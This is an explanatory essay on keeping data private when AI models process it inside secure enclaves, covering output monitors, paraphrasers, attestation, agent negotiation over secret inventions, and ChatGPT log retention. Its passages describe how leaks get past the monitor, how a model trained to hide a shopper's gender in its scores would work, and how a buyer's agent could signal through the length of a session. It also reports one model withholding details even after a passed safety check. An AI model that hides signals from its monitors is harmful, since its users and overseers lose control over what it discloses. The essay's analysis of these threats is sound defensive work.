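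Once Alice has checked the attestation and sent her encrypted document, Bob sends his encrypted question. The model might draft this reply: "Largely, but the raised troponin suggests damage to the heart." A second model, the monitor, checks the draft for anything on Alice's list, stated or paraphrased. If it finds nothing, the software releases the draft unchanged. Here it finds the troponin result, so a third step, the paraphraser, rewrites the reply without it, perhaps as "Largely, but not every finding fits." If the software can't parse the monitor's verdict, it treats the draft as a leak.

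Bob can tell even from the rewritten reply that some finding doesn't fit. The paraphraser can't remove that clue without changing the answer, because the answer depends on the troponin result. Alice would have to decide whether to allow a reply that hints at the result or restrict Bob to a question about the pain alone.

### Padding, and what the delay gives away

Models write one token at a time, so anyone who times a reply can estimate its length. If two companies ask which categories their lists share, a longer wait suggests that they share more. Duddu and He therefore make the model generate a fixed number of tokens, 48 for a single question. The model fills any unused space with padding, which the software later removes.

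Their own measurements suggest that this protection is incomplete. The padding fixes the length of the first draft, but the later steps vary in how long they take. The monitor adds 8.6 seconds to every reply, and the paraphraser adds another 29.4 seconds when it has to rewrite one, so a clean reply takes about 11 seconds and a rewritten one about 40. Bob can tell from the delay that the draft contained something on Alice's list, even if the rewritten text reveals nothing. Like a revealing refusal, the delay depends on the true answer. Running the paraphraser every time and holding all replies for the same fixed period would remove this difference, but most replies would take almost four times as long.

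### A chain of signed proofs

Bob may also want evidence that the reply came from the agreed model and the right document. The enclave signs a proof of each step. One contains a hash of the model and another a hash of Alice's document. The proof of inference then links them:

σ_inference = Sign(Hash(system prompt, σ_document, σ_model, draft), nonce).

If anyone swaps the model or the document, the proof no longer matches. Separate proofs cover the monitor's verdict and the paraphraser's rewrite. For databases, a sixth proof shows that the system scanned every record.

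These proofs take little computing time. Hashing the model takes about a minute and only has to be done once, and the hardware's signatures add around 0.1% to the running time for questions about documents. Several questioners can share a signature. The software combines the hashes of their questions and answers in pairs until a single hash remains, which the hardware signs. Each person receives just enough of the other hashes to recompute the signed one.

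The proofs themselves can leak a little. A paraphraser's proof exists only if the monitor flagged the draft, so anyone who receives it learns that the draft was flagged, as they could from the delay. Duddu and He also assume that owners publish hashes of their private inputs, and state that a hash reveals nothing about the original. That is reasonable for a long document but not for a salary, because anyone can hash all 100,000 whole-dollar salaries up to $100,000 in moments and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, before hashing. Duddu and He mention salts for the shared signatures, but their formula for private inputs doesn't include one.

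### Shared lists and searchable databases

The first of three applications is answering questions about one document. In the second, several parties submit private lists and learn only which categories the lists share. For example, two banks might each submit a list of suspicious accounts. One list describes a customer who keeps making deposits just under $10,000, and the other describes an account that splits deposits to stay below a threshold. Cryptographic methods for comparing lists look for identical or nearly identical entries, but a model can recognize that both entries describe the same trick.

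The third application is a private database, such as a collection of patient notes. A physician might ask which record describes chest pain relieved by rest. An ordinary search tool would fetch only the few most similar records. The operator can't read them, but can see which parts of memory the program uses, and could work out from that which patient the physician was asking about.

Duddu and He avoid this by reading every record in the same order for every question. The model writes a short note on each record, containing only what is relevant to the question, then answers from the notes. An observer trying to identify a relevant record from the memory accesses succeeded 63% of the time with an ordinary search and 5% with the full scan, no better than guessing. The length of each note could still reveal something, so they suggest padding the notes too.

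A full scan takes two to three seconds per record, so one question to a database of 100,000 records would take more than two days. Several questioners can share a scan, which reduces the computing time per question, but Duddu and He accept that larger databases would need another design.

### How much still leaked

Duddu and He tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, was both the monitor and the paraphraser. The documents came from public benchmarks for reading comprehension, Wikipedia categories and questions that need several sources. Each application had 100 test documents or questions.

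The table shows how often replies about a single document disclosed something sensitive, word for word or in paraphrase. The hostile questions used known methods for breaking a model's rules, such as showing it two dozen examples of the forbidden behaviour. The indirect questions asked the model to describe a secret or spell it out.

| Model | Type of question | Original model | After training | With monitor and paraphraser |
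|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | ordinary | 1% | 12% | 2% |
| | hostile | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| | indirect | 64% | 21% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | ordinary | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| | hostile | 100% | 12% | 1% |
| | indirect | 49% | 34% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | ordinary | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| | hostile | 59% | 21% | 2% |
| | indirect | 66% | 19% | 3% |

An enclave alone isn't enough, since the original models ran in one and still revealed secrets to almost anyone who asked in the right way. Training greatly reduced leakage on hostile questions. But it increased leakage on ordinary questions in six of the nine combinations of model and application, though some of the increases were small compared with the variation between runs. In the database application, it also raised Gemma's leakage on indirect questions from 67% to 89%. The monitor and paraphraser cut that to 5%, and no combination leaked more than 5%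 with all the safeguards in place.

Whether a 5% chance of disclosure per reply is low enough depends on how many questions Bob can ask. Over twenty independent replies, the chance of at least one disclosure is 64%.

The answers stayed nearly as accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many words a reply shares with the correct answer, scores for questions about documents fell by 0.01 to 0.02. Training had lowered them further, but the paraphraser mostly restored them by cutting unnecessary text. The worst result was for shared lists, where Gemma's score fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The models also lost 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points on general tests of knowledge and common sense.

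### What the leakage scores leave out

These scores cover only sensitive items identified in advance. Duddu and He found them with Microsoft Presidio, a tool they set to detect names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. Those settings wouldn't cover the smoking or the troponin result in the angina example. An item missing from the list plays no part in training, the monitor doesn't check for it, and the scoring doesn't count its disclosure. Duddu and He therefore call their figures a lower bound on the true leakage. They leave measuring the gap, using sensitive items labelled by people, to future work.

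They also removed every question whose correct answer overlapped with a sensitive item, so that accuracy and secrecy couldn't conflict. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but it leaves out questions whose answers depend on a secret, as Bob's does. Those questions are the most likely to cause trouble and the hardest for an owner to decide how to handle.

For scoring, an exact-match search counted secrets that appeared word for word, and a text judge looked for paraphrases, partial statements and simple encodings. Duddu and He chose a judge from a different family than the three models they tested, to avoid bias. But the judge was Qwen3-8B, the same model as the monitor, so if Qwen3-8B can't recognize a certain kind of hint, the monitor will let it through and the judge won't count it. For shared lists, the judge's figures were identical to those of the exact search in all 27 comparisons,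 so either no model paraphrased a secret there or the judge failed to detect it.

The monitor also missed some leaks by this measure. It caught between 93% and 98% of those in replies about documents, but only 75% of those in shared lists from OLMo. Nobody trained a decoder to detect secrets from the style or length of the replies, although such decoders have found signals that text judges miss.

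The test was demanding in other respects, because the attacker knew the sensitive items and tailored questions to extract them, whereas a real attacker would first have to discover what they were. Duddu and He also tried questions designed to fool both the model and the monitor, and report that these were not effective against the trained models. But one of their two main attack methods chose from only five fixed strategies, so a patient attacker might do better.

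Hardware side channels, the traces that a protected program leaves outside the enclave, were out of scope. Breckenridge and colleagues cite attacks that extract information from the processor's instruction counts and performance counters. Physical attacks on the hardware can go further and expose the signing key. Duddu and He reply that defending against side channels is a separate problem and that existing defences can be added to their system. That is reasonable for a research prototype, but Alice would still need to know whether the machine that held her document had those defences.

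They used small models so that everything would fit on one H100, but they also expect the method to extend to larger models because others have used the same kind of training on models with up to 70 billion parameters. They did not test this, and larger models leaked more in the story experiment.

### What a signature can certify

Even flawless hardware would prove only that a particular program produced a particular reply. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) makes this point about models that score funding applications. A poorly trained model that runs exactly as approved will still produce bad scores, even though their origin can be verified.

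In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) had an enclave certify that an AI agent's replies had passed through a published safety filter. They altered the filter's code, the signed statement or the reply 210 times, and verification detected every change. But one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, recognized only 54% of unsafe texts in their test, so users could be certain that the filter had run and still receive unsafe replies.

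Someone could also choose a model because it leaks private data. Breckenridge and colleagues built their system to issue credentials, such as a score from 0 to 100 that uses a shopper's private purchase history to rate their knowledge of electronics. The company that wants the score may supply a fine-tuned model. In their attack, the company trains the model to end the score in 5 if the shopper is a man and in 0 if the shopper is a woman. Each score stays within 5 points of an honest one, so the shopper sees nothing wrong, and attestation confirms that the agreed model produced the score.

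The attack worked poorly because a score leaves so little room to hide a signal. The company inferred the shopper's gender correctly 55% to 65% of the time, compared with at least 97% when the model could output the gender directly. Its guesses about whether the shopper had bought a particular doll were close to chance. Breckenridge and colleagues warn that stronger attacks could do better, that a written explanation would leave far more room for a signal than a score, and that small leaks add up when several credentials draw on the same data. The defence they consider most reliable is to remove irrelevant fields before the model reads anything, as a minimizer does for a personal assistant.

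Attestation also helps attackers in one respect. Alice can check a model only if somebody has published it. Bob can then download the same model and practise on it or train a decoder on its replies before he asks his first real question.

One way to narrow the gap is to sign a test result along with the model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests on a model inside an enclave, which signed a statement linking the score to the model's hash. When someone later uses the model, a second enclave checks that the model's hash matches. With a leakage test in place of a safety test, Alice could know that the model reading her document was the one that had leaked in, say, 2% of test replies. She still couldn't know how it would handle her document, which wasn't in the test.

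A stronger solution is to put the protection in ordinary code that anyone can analyse. In the system that Cheu and colleagues built at Google, a small model in an enclave sorts transcripts of recordings by topic. Other code in the enclave counts the topics and adds noise before releasing anything. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that the differential privacy guarantee holds whatever the model is asked, even if a developer writes a prompt to single out one user. They report a privacy loss ε of 1 for an analysis of Google's Recorder app. Here the signature does certify that the output is safe, because it identifies code with a mathematical proof of privacy.

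That method can't answer Bob's question about one patient, since the noise would hide the answer. The nearest equivalent is a short list of permitted replies. If a simple program in the enclave releases only "consistent", "not consistent" or "unclear", attestation proves that a reply contains at most about 1.6 bits of information, but not that the reply is correct.

### Forgetting the document but not the count

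Shumailov and colleagues put statelessness first among their conditions, but it isn't one of the six requirements that Duddu and He set for their system. Their enclave loads the model once and uses it for many questions. Answering a question doesn't change the model, but the software around it could keep a copy of Alice's document. She would have to rely on someone having read the attested code to make sure that it doesn't. Shumailov and colleagues noted that the H100, which Duddu and He used, has no built-in way to guarantee a clean state, so operators may have to switch the power off and on between sessions.

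Other systems handle this more directly. Schnabl and colleagues' system starts a new enclave for each session, with blank memory and no permanent storage. After every upload, Cheu and colleagues' system completely resets the software that runs the model.

But a system that retains nothing can't count questions, and Duddu and He describe no limit on how many Bob may ask. Their monitor checks one reply at a time, so it wouldn't detect a halving strategy like the one used to find a salary in seventeen questions.

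Cheu and colleagues show how an enclave can keep the count without storing the data. A separate program in its own enclave holds the keys that decrypt users' uploads and a record of how much of the privacy budget remains. The record can be very short, such as a note that all data from before a certain date has no budget left. An operator who restarts the program to wipe the record also destroys the keys, so the data becomes unreadable. Alice could use the same arrangement to limit Bob to ten questions. If she wanted a gate that checked each new question against the earlier ones, the enclave would also have to store those questions and its replies.

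## Negotiating over a secret invention inside an enclave

Alice wanted Bob to learn one fact about her document. An inventor seeking a buyer has a harder problem, because the buyer needs to examine the whole invention before deciding but must not keep any of it without paying. Here the inventor is the data owner and the buyer is the questioner.

### Arrow's paradox

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why such sales are difficult. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then a buyer "has in effect acquired it without cost", since the inventor can't make the buyer forget it.

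Arrow suggested that buyers might instead rely on the average value of similar information in the past. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains that inventors with above-average ideas then get too little for them and leave the market. This lowers the average, and therefore the price, so more inventors leave until only worthless ideas remain.

The law protects the inventor only partly. Arrow noted that using information productively tends to reveal some of it, and that it is hard to define an item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. A buyer can sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but the inventor still has to notice any misuse and prove it in court.

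### Two agents in a sealed room

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a technical replacement for the NDA. The inventor and the buyer each send an AI agent into a secure enclave. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave simultaneously releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the inventor. If either agent withdraws, or an agreed time runs out, the enclave deletes the session.

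*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) explored an earlier version of the idea by simulating a market where buyers' agents inspect information and then forget it. Inspection led to better results in its experiments.

An inventor could also use cryptography to prove that an invention has a certain property without showing how it works. Stephenson and colleagues object that buyers may not know which properties to ask about. Someone who wants a forklift might ask only for proof that the product lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and end up buying an elephant. An agent that sees the product would avoid this mistake.

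### What the idea sells for

Let ω be the value of the invention to the buyer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let α be the fraction of that value the inventor could earn without the buyer. If the agents split the gain from a deal equally, the price is

*P* = αω + ½(ω − αω) = ½(1 + α)ω.

Suppose the idea is worth 0.8 to the buyer and 0.4 to the inventor working alone. The deal creates a gain of 0.4, which they split equally, so the buyer pays 0.6 and keeps 0.2. Without the enclave, the buyer could take the idea and pay nothing, so the inventor would keep it secret and earn 0.4, and the buyer would get nothing.

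### How valuable a secret an enclave can protect

The companies that run the enclaves might steal the invention themselves. Stephenson and colleagues therefore divide the secret among several providers, so that any *k* of them can reconstruct it together but a smaller group can't. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that someone detects a theft by *k* providers, and *C* the penalty for each thief. Undetected thieves get ω/*k* each, so theft doesn't pay as long as

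(1 − *p*ₖ) · ω/*k* ≤ *p*ₖ · *C*, which means ω ≤ *k* · *C* · *p*ₖ / (1 − *p*ₖ).

In the first inequality, the paper's main text prints *p*ᵏ, the *k*th power of *p*, instead of *p*ₖ. This must be a misprint, because the power doesn't lead to the limit printed next to it and would make large conspiracies harder to detect than small ones. The appendix uses *p*ₖ.

The appendix's example has five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret. A single breach has a 0.5% chance of detection, and conspiracies are easier to spot, so *p*₃ is 1 − 0.995⁹, or 4.4%, which makes the limit 0.138*C*. Stephenson and colleagues assume that a provider caught stealing would lose its whole enclave business, which they value at about $7.5 billion. Under that assumption, the enclaves can protect a secret worth about $1 billion.

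They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the result is sensitive to them. If working together didn't make the thieves easier to spot, *p*₃ would be 1.5% and the limit about $340 million. Thieves might also take every invention under negotiation in a single break-in, and the limit would then have to cover the inventions' combined value.

In the model, an inventor whose invention is worth more than the limit discloses only part of it. If the limit is 0.5 and the invention is worth 0.8, the inventor sells a part worth 0.5 for 0.375 and keeps the rest, which is worth 0.15 without the buyer. The total of 0.525 is more than the 0.4 the inventor would get by keeping the whole invention, but this works only if the invention can be divided this way.

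### When the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also consider a buyer's agent that aims for the right price but misses by a random amount. To limit the harm from these errors, the inventor's agent rejects any offer below the agreed share, and the buyer's agent has a fixed budget equal to the price of the best possible invention.

When the inventor's share is 60%, the buyer still gains on average if errors range up to 0.6 in either direction with the budget, or up to 0.4 without it. At the 75% share in the example above, those limits fall to about 0.29 and 0.25. The budget therefore adds little protection when the inventor can do well alone.

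The paper's model does not support its claim that these rules preserve most of the benefit. Half of the errors are negative, and the inventor's agent rejects any offer that is even slightly too low, so half of the deals fail however small the errors are. With a 75% share and errors of up to 0.2, the buyer's average gain over inventions of all values falls from 0.125 to about 0.017. If the inventor's agent accepted 0.58 for the idea worth 0.8, both sides would be better off than with no deal, but a buyer who knew the agent would accept such offers could deliberately offer less.

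The model also assumes that the buyer's agent can judge what the invention is worth. Stephenson and colleagues open with John Harrison, an eighteenth-century clockmaker who solved the problem of finding a ship's longitude and waited decades for his full reward. An agent in an enclave could have studied Harrison's design, but it couldn't have tested the clock at sea.

### What a failed negotiation reveals

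When a negotiation fails, the enclave deletes the conversation, but both sides still know that it failed. Stephenson and colleagues say that a fully secure enclave reveals no more than its final outputs do, and "no deal" is one of those outputs.

In the paper's model, this output happens to be harmless. Every idea with any value sells if the agents are perfect. When they are imperfect, half of the negotiations fail regardless of the idea's value, so a failure is no evidence of that value. Real negotiations would also fail for reasons that depend on the invention, and those failures would reveal information about it, just as a database's refusals can reveal information about its data.

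Suppose the buyer gives its agent a budget of 0.3, and the inventor's agent insists on 75% of the idea's value. If there is no deal, the buyer can infer that the idea is worth more than 0.4. If a second session with a budget of 0.45 also fails, the value must be above 0.6. If the buyer considered every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start, the expected value has now risen from 0.5 to 0.8, and the buyer has paid nothing. That might be enough to make the buyer's own researchers start work in the same field. Unlike with the seventeen questions about a salary, the buyer can't narrow the range from both sides, because the first budget that is high enough buys the idea.

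Stephenson and colleagues leave repeated dealings to future work, so this attack is an inference from their model. They note that a buyer could use a tight budget to push the price down, and suggest letting both sides inspect the budget first. That would expose such probing, but it would also show the inventor how much the buyer can pay.

Offers can reveal the buyer's private information too. Schlegel and Sun use the example of a pharmacist who sells the same customer a pill on two days. The customer values each day's pill at the same amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the pharmacist remembers the first day, the best opening price is 0.3. The next day, the pharmacist charges 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 again if the customer refused. Only customers who value the pill at 0.6 or more buy on the first day, so the pharmacist learns from a refusal that the value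 is below 0.6, even though the price was only 0.3.

The pharmacist earns less by remembering customers. The 40% of customers who buy on both days each pay 0.9 in total, and the 30% who value the pill at between 0.3 and 0.6 buy only on the second day and pay 0.3, so the pharmacist earns an average of 0.45 per customer. A pharmacist who reliably forgot each customer would charge 0.5 on both days, sell to half of them, and earn an average of 0.5 per customer over the two days. Forgetting can therefore benefit the side that forgets, but the NDAI enclave deletes only the agents' session, and the people outside remember the result.

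*Privacy and Data Balkanization* (2020) describes an earlier protocol with a similar limit, which tests whether a deal is possible before serious talks begin. If the buyer's bid isn't above the seller's lowest acceptable price, the seller learns that but not the bid itself. The seller could still learn more about the bid by repeating the test with a different price.

### A buyer's agent that sends signals

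The length of a session could reveal much more than its result. The buyer's agent sees the entire invention and follows the buyer's instructions. The buyer could tell it to leave at once if the invention uses a lithium battery, and otherwise to wait until time runs out. Both cases end without a deal, but the buyer can tell from the session's length whether the invention uses a lithium battery. If the agent can leave at the end of any minute in a one-hour session, its choice can carry up to log₂ 60, or about 5.9 bits, and the buyer could extract the design piece by piece over repeated sessions.

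Stephenson and colleagues don't discuss this attack, but the design they describe doesn't rule it out. Schlegel and Sun mention timing attacks on the processor's cache, which are a different problem, and suggest that agents check each other's reasoning for leaks. A simpler defence is for the enclave to announce every result at a fixed time. The inventor could also insist on inspecting the buyer's agent beforehand and limit the number of sessions.

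None of this hides that the negotiation took place. Stephenson and colleagues point out that just knowing something is possible can help a rival. During the Second World War, news that the Manhattan Project had achieved a controlled chain reaction would have steered other countries away from dead ends. They raise this as an objection to cryptographic proofs, but it also applies to enclaves, because an inventor has to say something about an invention to get a buyer to enter one. The buyer also reveals something by showing interest. In Schlegel and Sun's example, an oil company's offer for a house suggests that there is oil underneath it.

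### Can an agent tell that it is in an enclave?

The NDAI proposal works only if the inventor's agent is willing to discuss the invention. A model processes the same text the same way on an ordinary server and in an enclave, so its only information about where it is running comes from its context window.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to evidence about their surroundings. Each model played the inventor's agent and received a summary of the NDAI proposal and a buyer's request for full technical details. In the first of four conditions, the prompt said that there was no enclave and that messages might leak. In the second, it said that the model was in an enclave that would delete the messages if there was no deal. The last two conditions made the same claim but also required the model to call a tool that checks the enclave's attestation.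 The check passed in one condition and failed in the other.

The study used no real enclave and made up the results of the check. With ten inventions and five runs for each, it had 2,000 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored how much of the secret detail each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| Model | "No enclave" | "Enclave" | Check passes | Check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
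| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

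Every model disclosed less after a failed check than after the bare claim. After a successful check, seven models disclosed more, though GPT-5.2 and Opus barely changed, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed far less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety.

The drop for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash may have little to do with distrust. In at least half of their runs with a successful check, they disclosed nothing. They may have reported the result of the check and stopped, since the tool call added a step that the second condition didn't have. The study also scored only the first reply, and a cautious negotiator might share details gradually even in a place it trusts.

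The first column is the most worrying for an inventor, because GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 disclosed about 60% of the secret details after reading that their messages might leak. Opus was too cautious and withheld three quarters of the details even when the check passed. If those details accounted for three quarters of the value, an inventor whose idea is worth 0.8 would get 0.45 instead of 0.6.

A model can't solve this problem just by being more careful, because whoever runs it can fake the evidence. *Making Credible Deals With AI* (Potham, 2026) makes this point about AI developers, who control both a model's context and the results its tools return. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, a research centre announced in November 2026, is developing proofs that would let agents check each other's claims without seeing the confidential records behind them. But an agent that relies on someone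 else's software to check a proof still has to trust that software.

The inventor can check the enclave instead, using ordinary software on their computer that verifies the attestation and sends the invention only if the signature is valid. The inventor can then tell the agent to disclose everything, whereas in the study it was prompted to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks. An operator who ran the agent outside an enclave and lied to it would gain nothing, because the inventor's software would not have sent the invention.

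This doesn't protect a personal assistant that already holds its user's secrets on an ordinary server. The assistant may accept the other side's claim that their conversation is taking place in an enclave. In the study, the claim alone raised average disclosure by almost half, although the claim was in the system prompt, which models generally give more weight to than a stranger's message.

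## Keeping and deleting records: the ChatGPT court order and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The inventor's enclave deletes a failed negotiation automatically, but most people who tell a chatbot something private have only the company's promise to delete it. OpenAI promised that when a user deleted a ChatGPT conversation, it would disappear from the account immediately and from the company's systems within 30 days. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap (2025), stated the exception: "unless we are required to retain it for legal or security reasons". In May 2025, a judge required OpenAI to retain deleted conversations.

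### An order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their language models, and other publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs, which might show the chatbot reproducing their articles. In January 2025, they asked the court to make OpenAI keep all of the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI replied that it had to consider users' wishes and privacy laws around the world.

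By May, OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would set those chats aside without an order. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, therefore ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

According to Lightcap, the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most customers of OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for universities. OpenAI stores those conversations too, so only the scope of the order protected them. The order also didn't affect API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never logs their prompts or replies. To obtain those, a court would have had to make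 OpenAI start recording conversations, a much bigger demand than telling it to stop deleting them.

OpenAI argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people without evidence to justify it. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. One reason, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports, was that he found it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

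### What OpenAI still had to keep

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats as of September 26, 2025, after four and a half months. OpenAI could delete new chats again, but it had to keep those it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains, mostly news sites, that the publishers had listed.

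If someone in Ohio deleted a question about an illness in June 2025, OpenAI could therefore still have a copy that October. The continuing duty to keep data did not cover someone in Paris who did the same. Lightcap's October update says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small, audited legal and security team can access it. The period starts before the order, probably because chats deleted in late April were still within their 30-day wait when Wang issued it.

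### Twenty million conversations, then 88 million more

The publishers also wanted to read conversations, and most of what they received came from chats that users had never deleted. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample excluded temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, so deletion did protect people who had used it early enough.

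OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, and Wang ordered it to do so. Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), he found that she had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. He considered users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls are wiretapped, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI and because OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. The second reason wouldn't apply to a service that kept no conversations.

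OpenAI removed identifying details before it handed over the chats. Its first version, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January. Balancing privacy and usability is hard because removing names isn't enough to protect people's privacy, as the attacks on Clio showed.

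In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) quotes her instruction that the two sides agree on how to protect users' identities. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) explains that the chats dated from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text. According to the publishers, OpenAI had assembled the larger collection by June 2023 to study how often its models repeated their training data, and had already removed personal details from it. Users could not have learned from their chat history that this copy existed.

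OpenAI has to hand over chats, and it says Anthropic was willing to produce five million of its own users' conversations in another lawsuit.

### Accused of deleting too much

In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for destroying evidence. Their brief (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the preservation order and lost about 5% of the 20 million selected chats before handing over the sample. OpenAI replaced those chats, along with another 731,402 that it said had been affected by a processing error. The brief also alleges that OpenAI deleted billions of other conversations, compressed billions more so that nobody could search them, and wrongly told the court that it had no tools to search its logs.

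These are one side's allegations. OpenAI answered in August that the publishers were trying to avoid proving their case, and that it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American history (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). In September, both sides asked for a ruling without a trial. The publishers were still waiting for one in early November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

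If the publishers are right, some users got the deletion they had asked for, despite the order. But those users couldn't have known it, because ordinary customers don't have the legal powers the publishers used to investigate. Even with those powers, the publishers needed two years, at least fourteen motions and an OpenAI employee's sworn testimony to find out what the company had kept, and the two sides still disagree.

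The case mostly supports the view that a deletion policy lasts only while the operator is free and willing to follow it. OpenAI objected to the order but had to suspend its policy for millions of people. The research collection shows that an operator can also make extra copies for its own reasons. But a court can't recover data that an operator has actually deleted, so deleting data quickly leaves less for a later order to cover.

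### Apple's five requirements

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to make users' data technically hard to retain, so that they don't have to rely only on a policy. It handles requests too demanding for the model on a person's iPhone or Mac. Apple set out five requirements for it in *Private Cloud Compute: A new frontier for AI privacy in the cloud* (2024).

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
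| Stateless computation | The server uses personal data only to answer the request, and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs |
| Enforceable guarantees | The system's technical design enforces the promises, without relying on staff to follow rules |
| No privileged access | Apple's engineers have no special way in, even during an outage |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one chosen user without attacking the whole system |
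| Verifiable transparency | Outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published |

A Private Cloud Compute server deletes a request's data once it has sent the reply. As a further safeguard, it encrypts its storage with a random key that it replaces at every restart and never saves, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. The servers have no remote login or general-purpose logging. Log entries and measurements can leave the machine only if they are of types that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance.

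To prevent targeting, requests go through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. Each request carries a single-use credential that proves it comes from a legitimate user without revealing which one. An attacker who controlled one server in a thousand might see about a thousandth of all requests, but couldn't steer Bob's towards that server. (Bob could still identify himself by putting his name in the request.)

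Such credentials are another way to count questions without storing them. A data owner could give Bob ten credentials, and the system would need to record only which ones he had used.

### How a phone chooses a server

Before the phone sends anything private, it gets a list of available servers. Each server supplies a public encryption key and a signed attestation of the software it is running. The phone checks the signature and looks for the same software in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove any without detection. The phone then encrypts the request so that only servers that pass both checks can read it. If Apple secretly installed a version that saved requests, the phone wouldn't send requests to that server unless the version was in the log.

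Apple promised to publish every version of the software within 90 days of logging it. In October 2024 it also released a detailed security guide, the source code for some important parts, and a tool that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac. It offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Researchers can therefore look for backdoors or code that secretly copies data. For most of the system, they have to work from compiled code, which is harder to analyse than source code, and they can't inspect the chips in Apple's data centres. A harmful version could also be in use for up to 90 days before anyone outside Apple could examine it, although the log entry would remain as evidence.

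Apple couldn't comply with an order like Wang's just by switching off a deletion program, because Private Cloud Compute has no store of conversations to preserve. It would have to write software that keeps them, add it to the public log and install it on its servers. A court might order that, and Apple also writes the phone software that checks the servers, so the design still depends on Apple. But it makes it much harder for Apple to start keeping conversations, by choice or under an order, without anyone noticing.

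### WhatsApp and Google

Meta announced a similar system, Private Processing, in 2025, for features such as summarizing unread WhatsApp messages. It combines secure hardware from AMD and Nvidia with an outside relay and a public record of approved software. Meta hired the security firms NCC Group and Trail of Bits to examine it. Trail of Bits found serious faults, including settings that the attestation didn't cover, which someone who controlled a server could have used to change the server's behavior without failing the check. According to Trail of Bits, Meta fixed the most serious problems.

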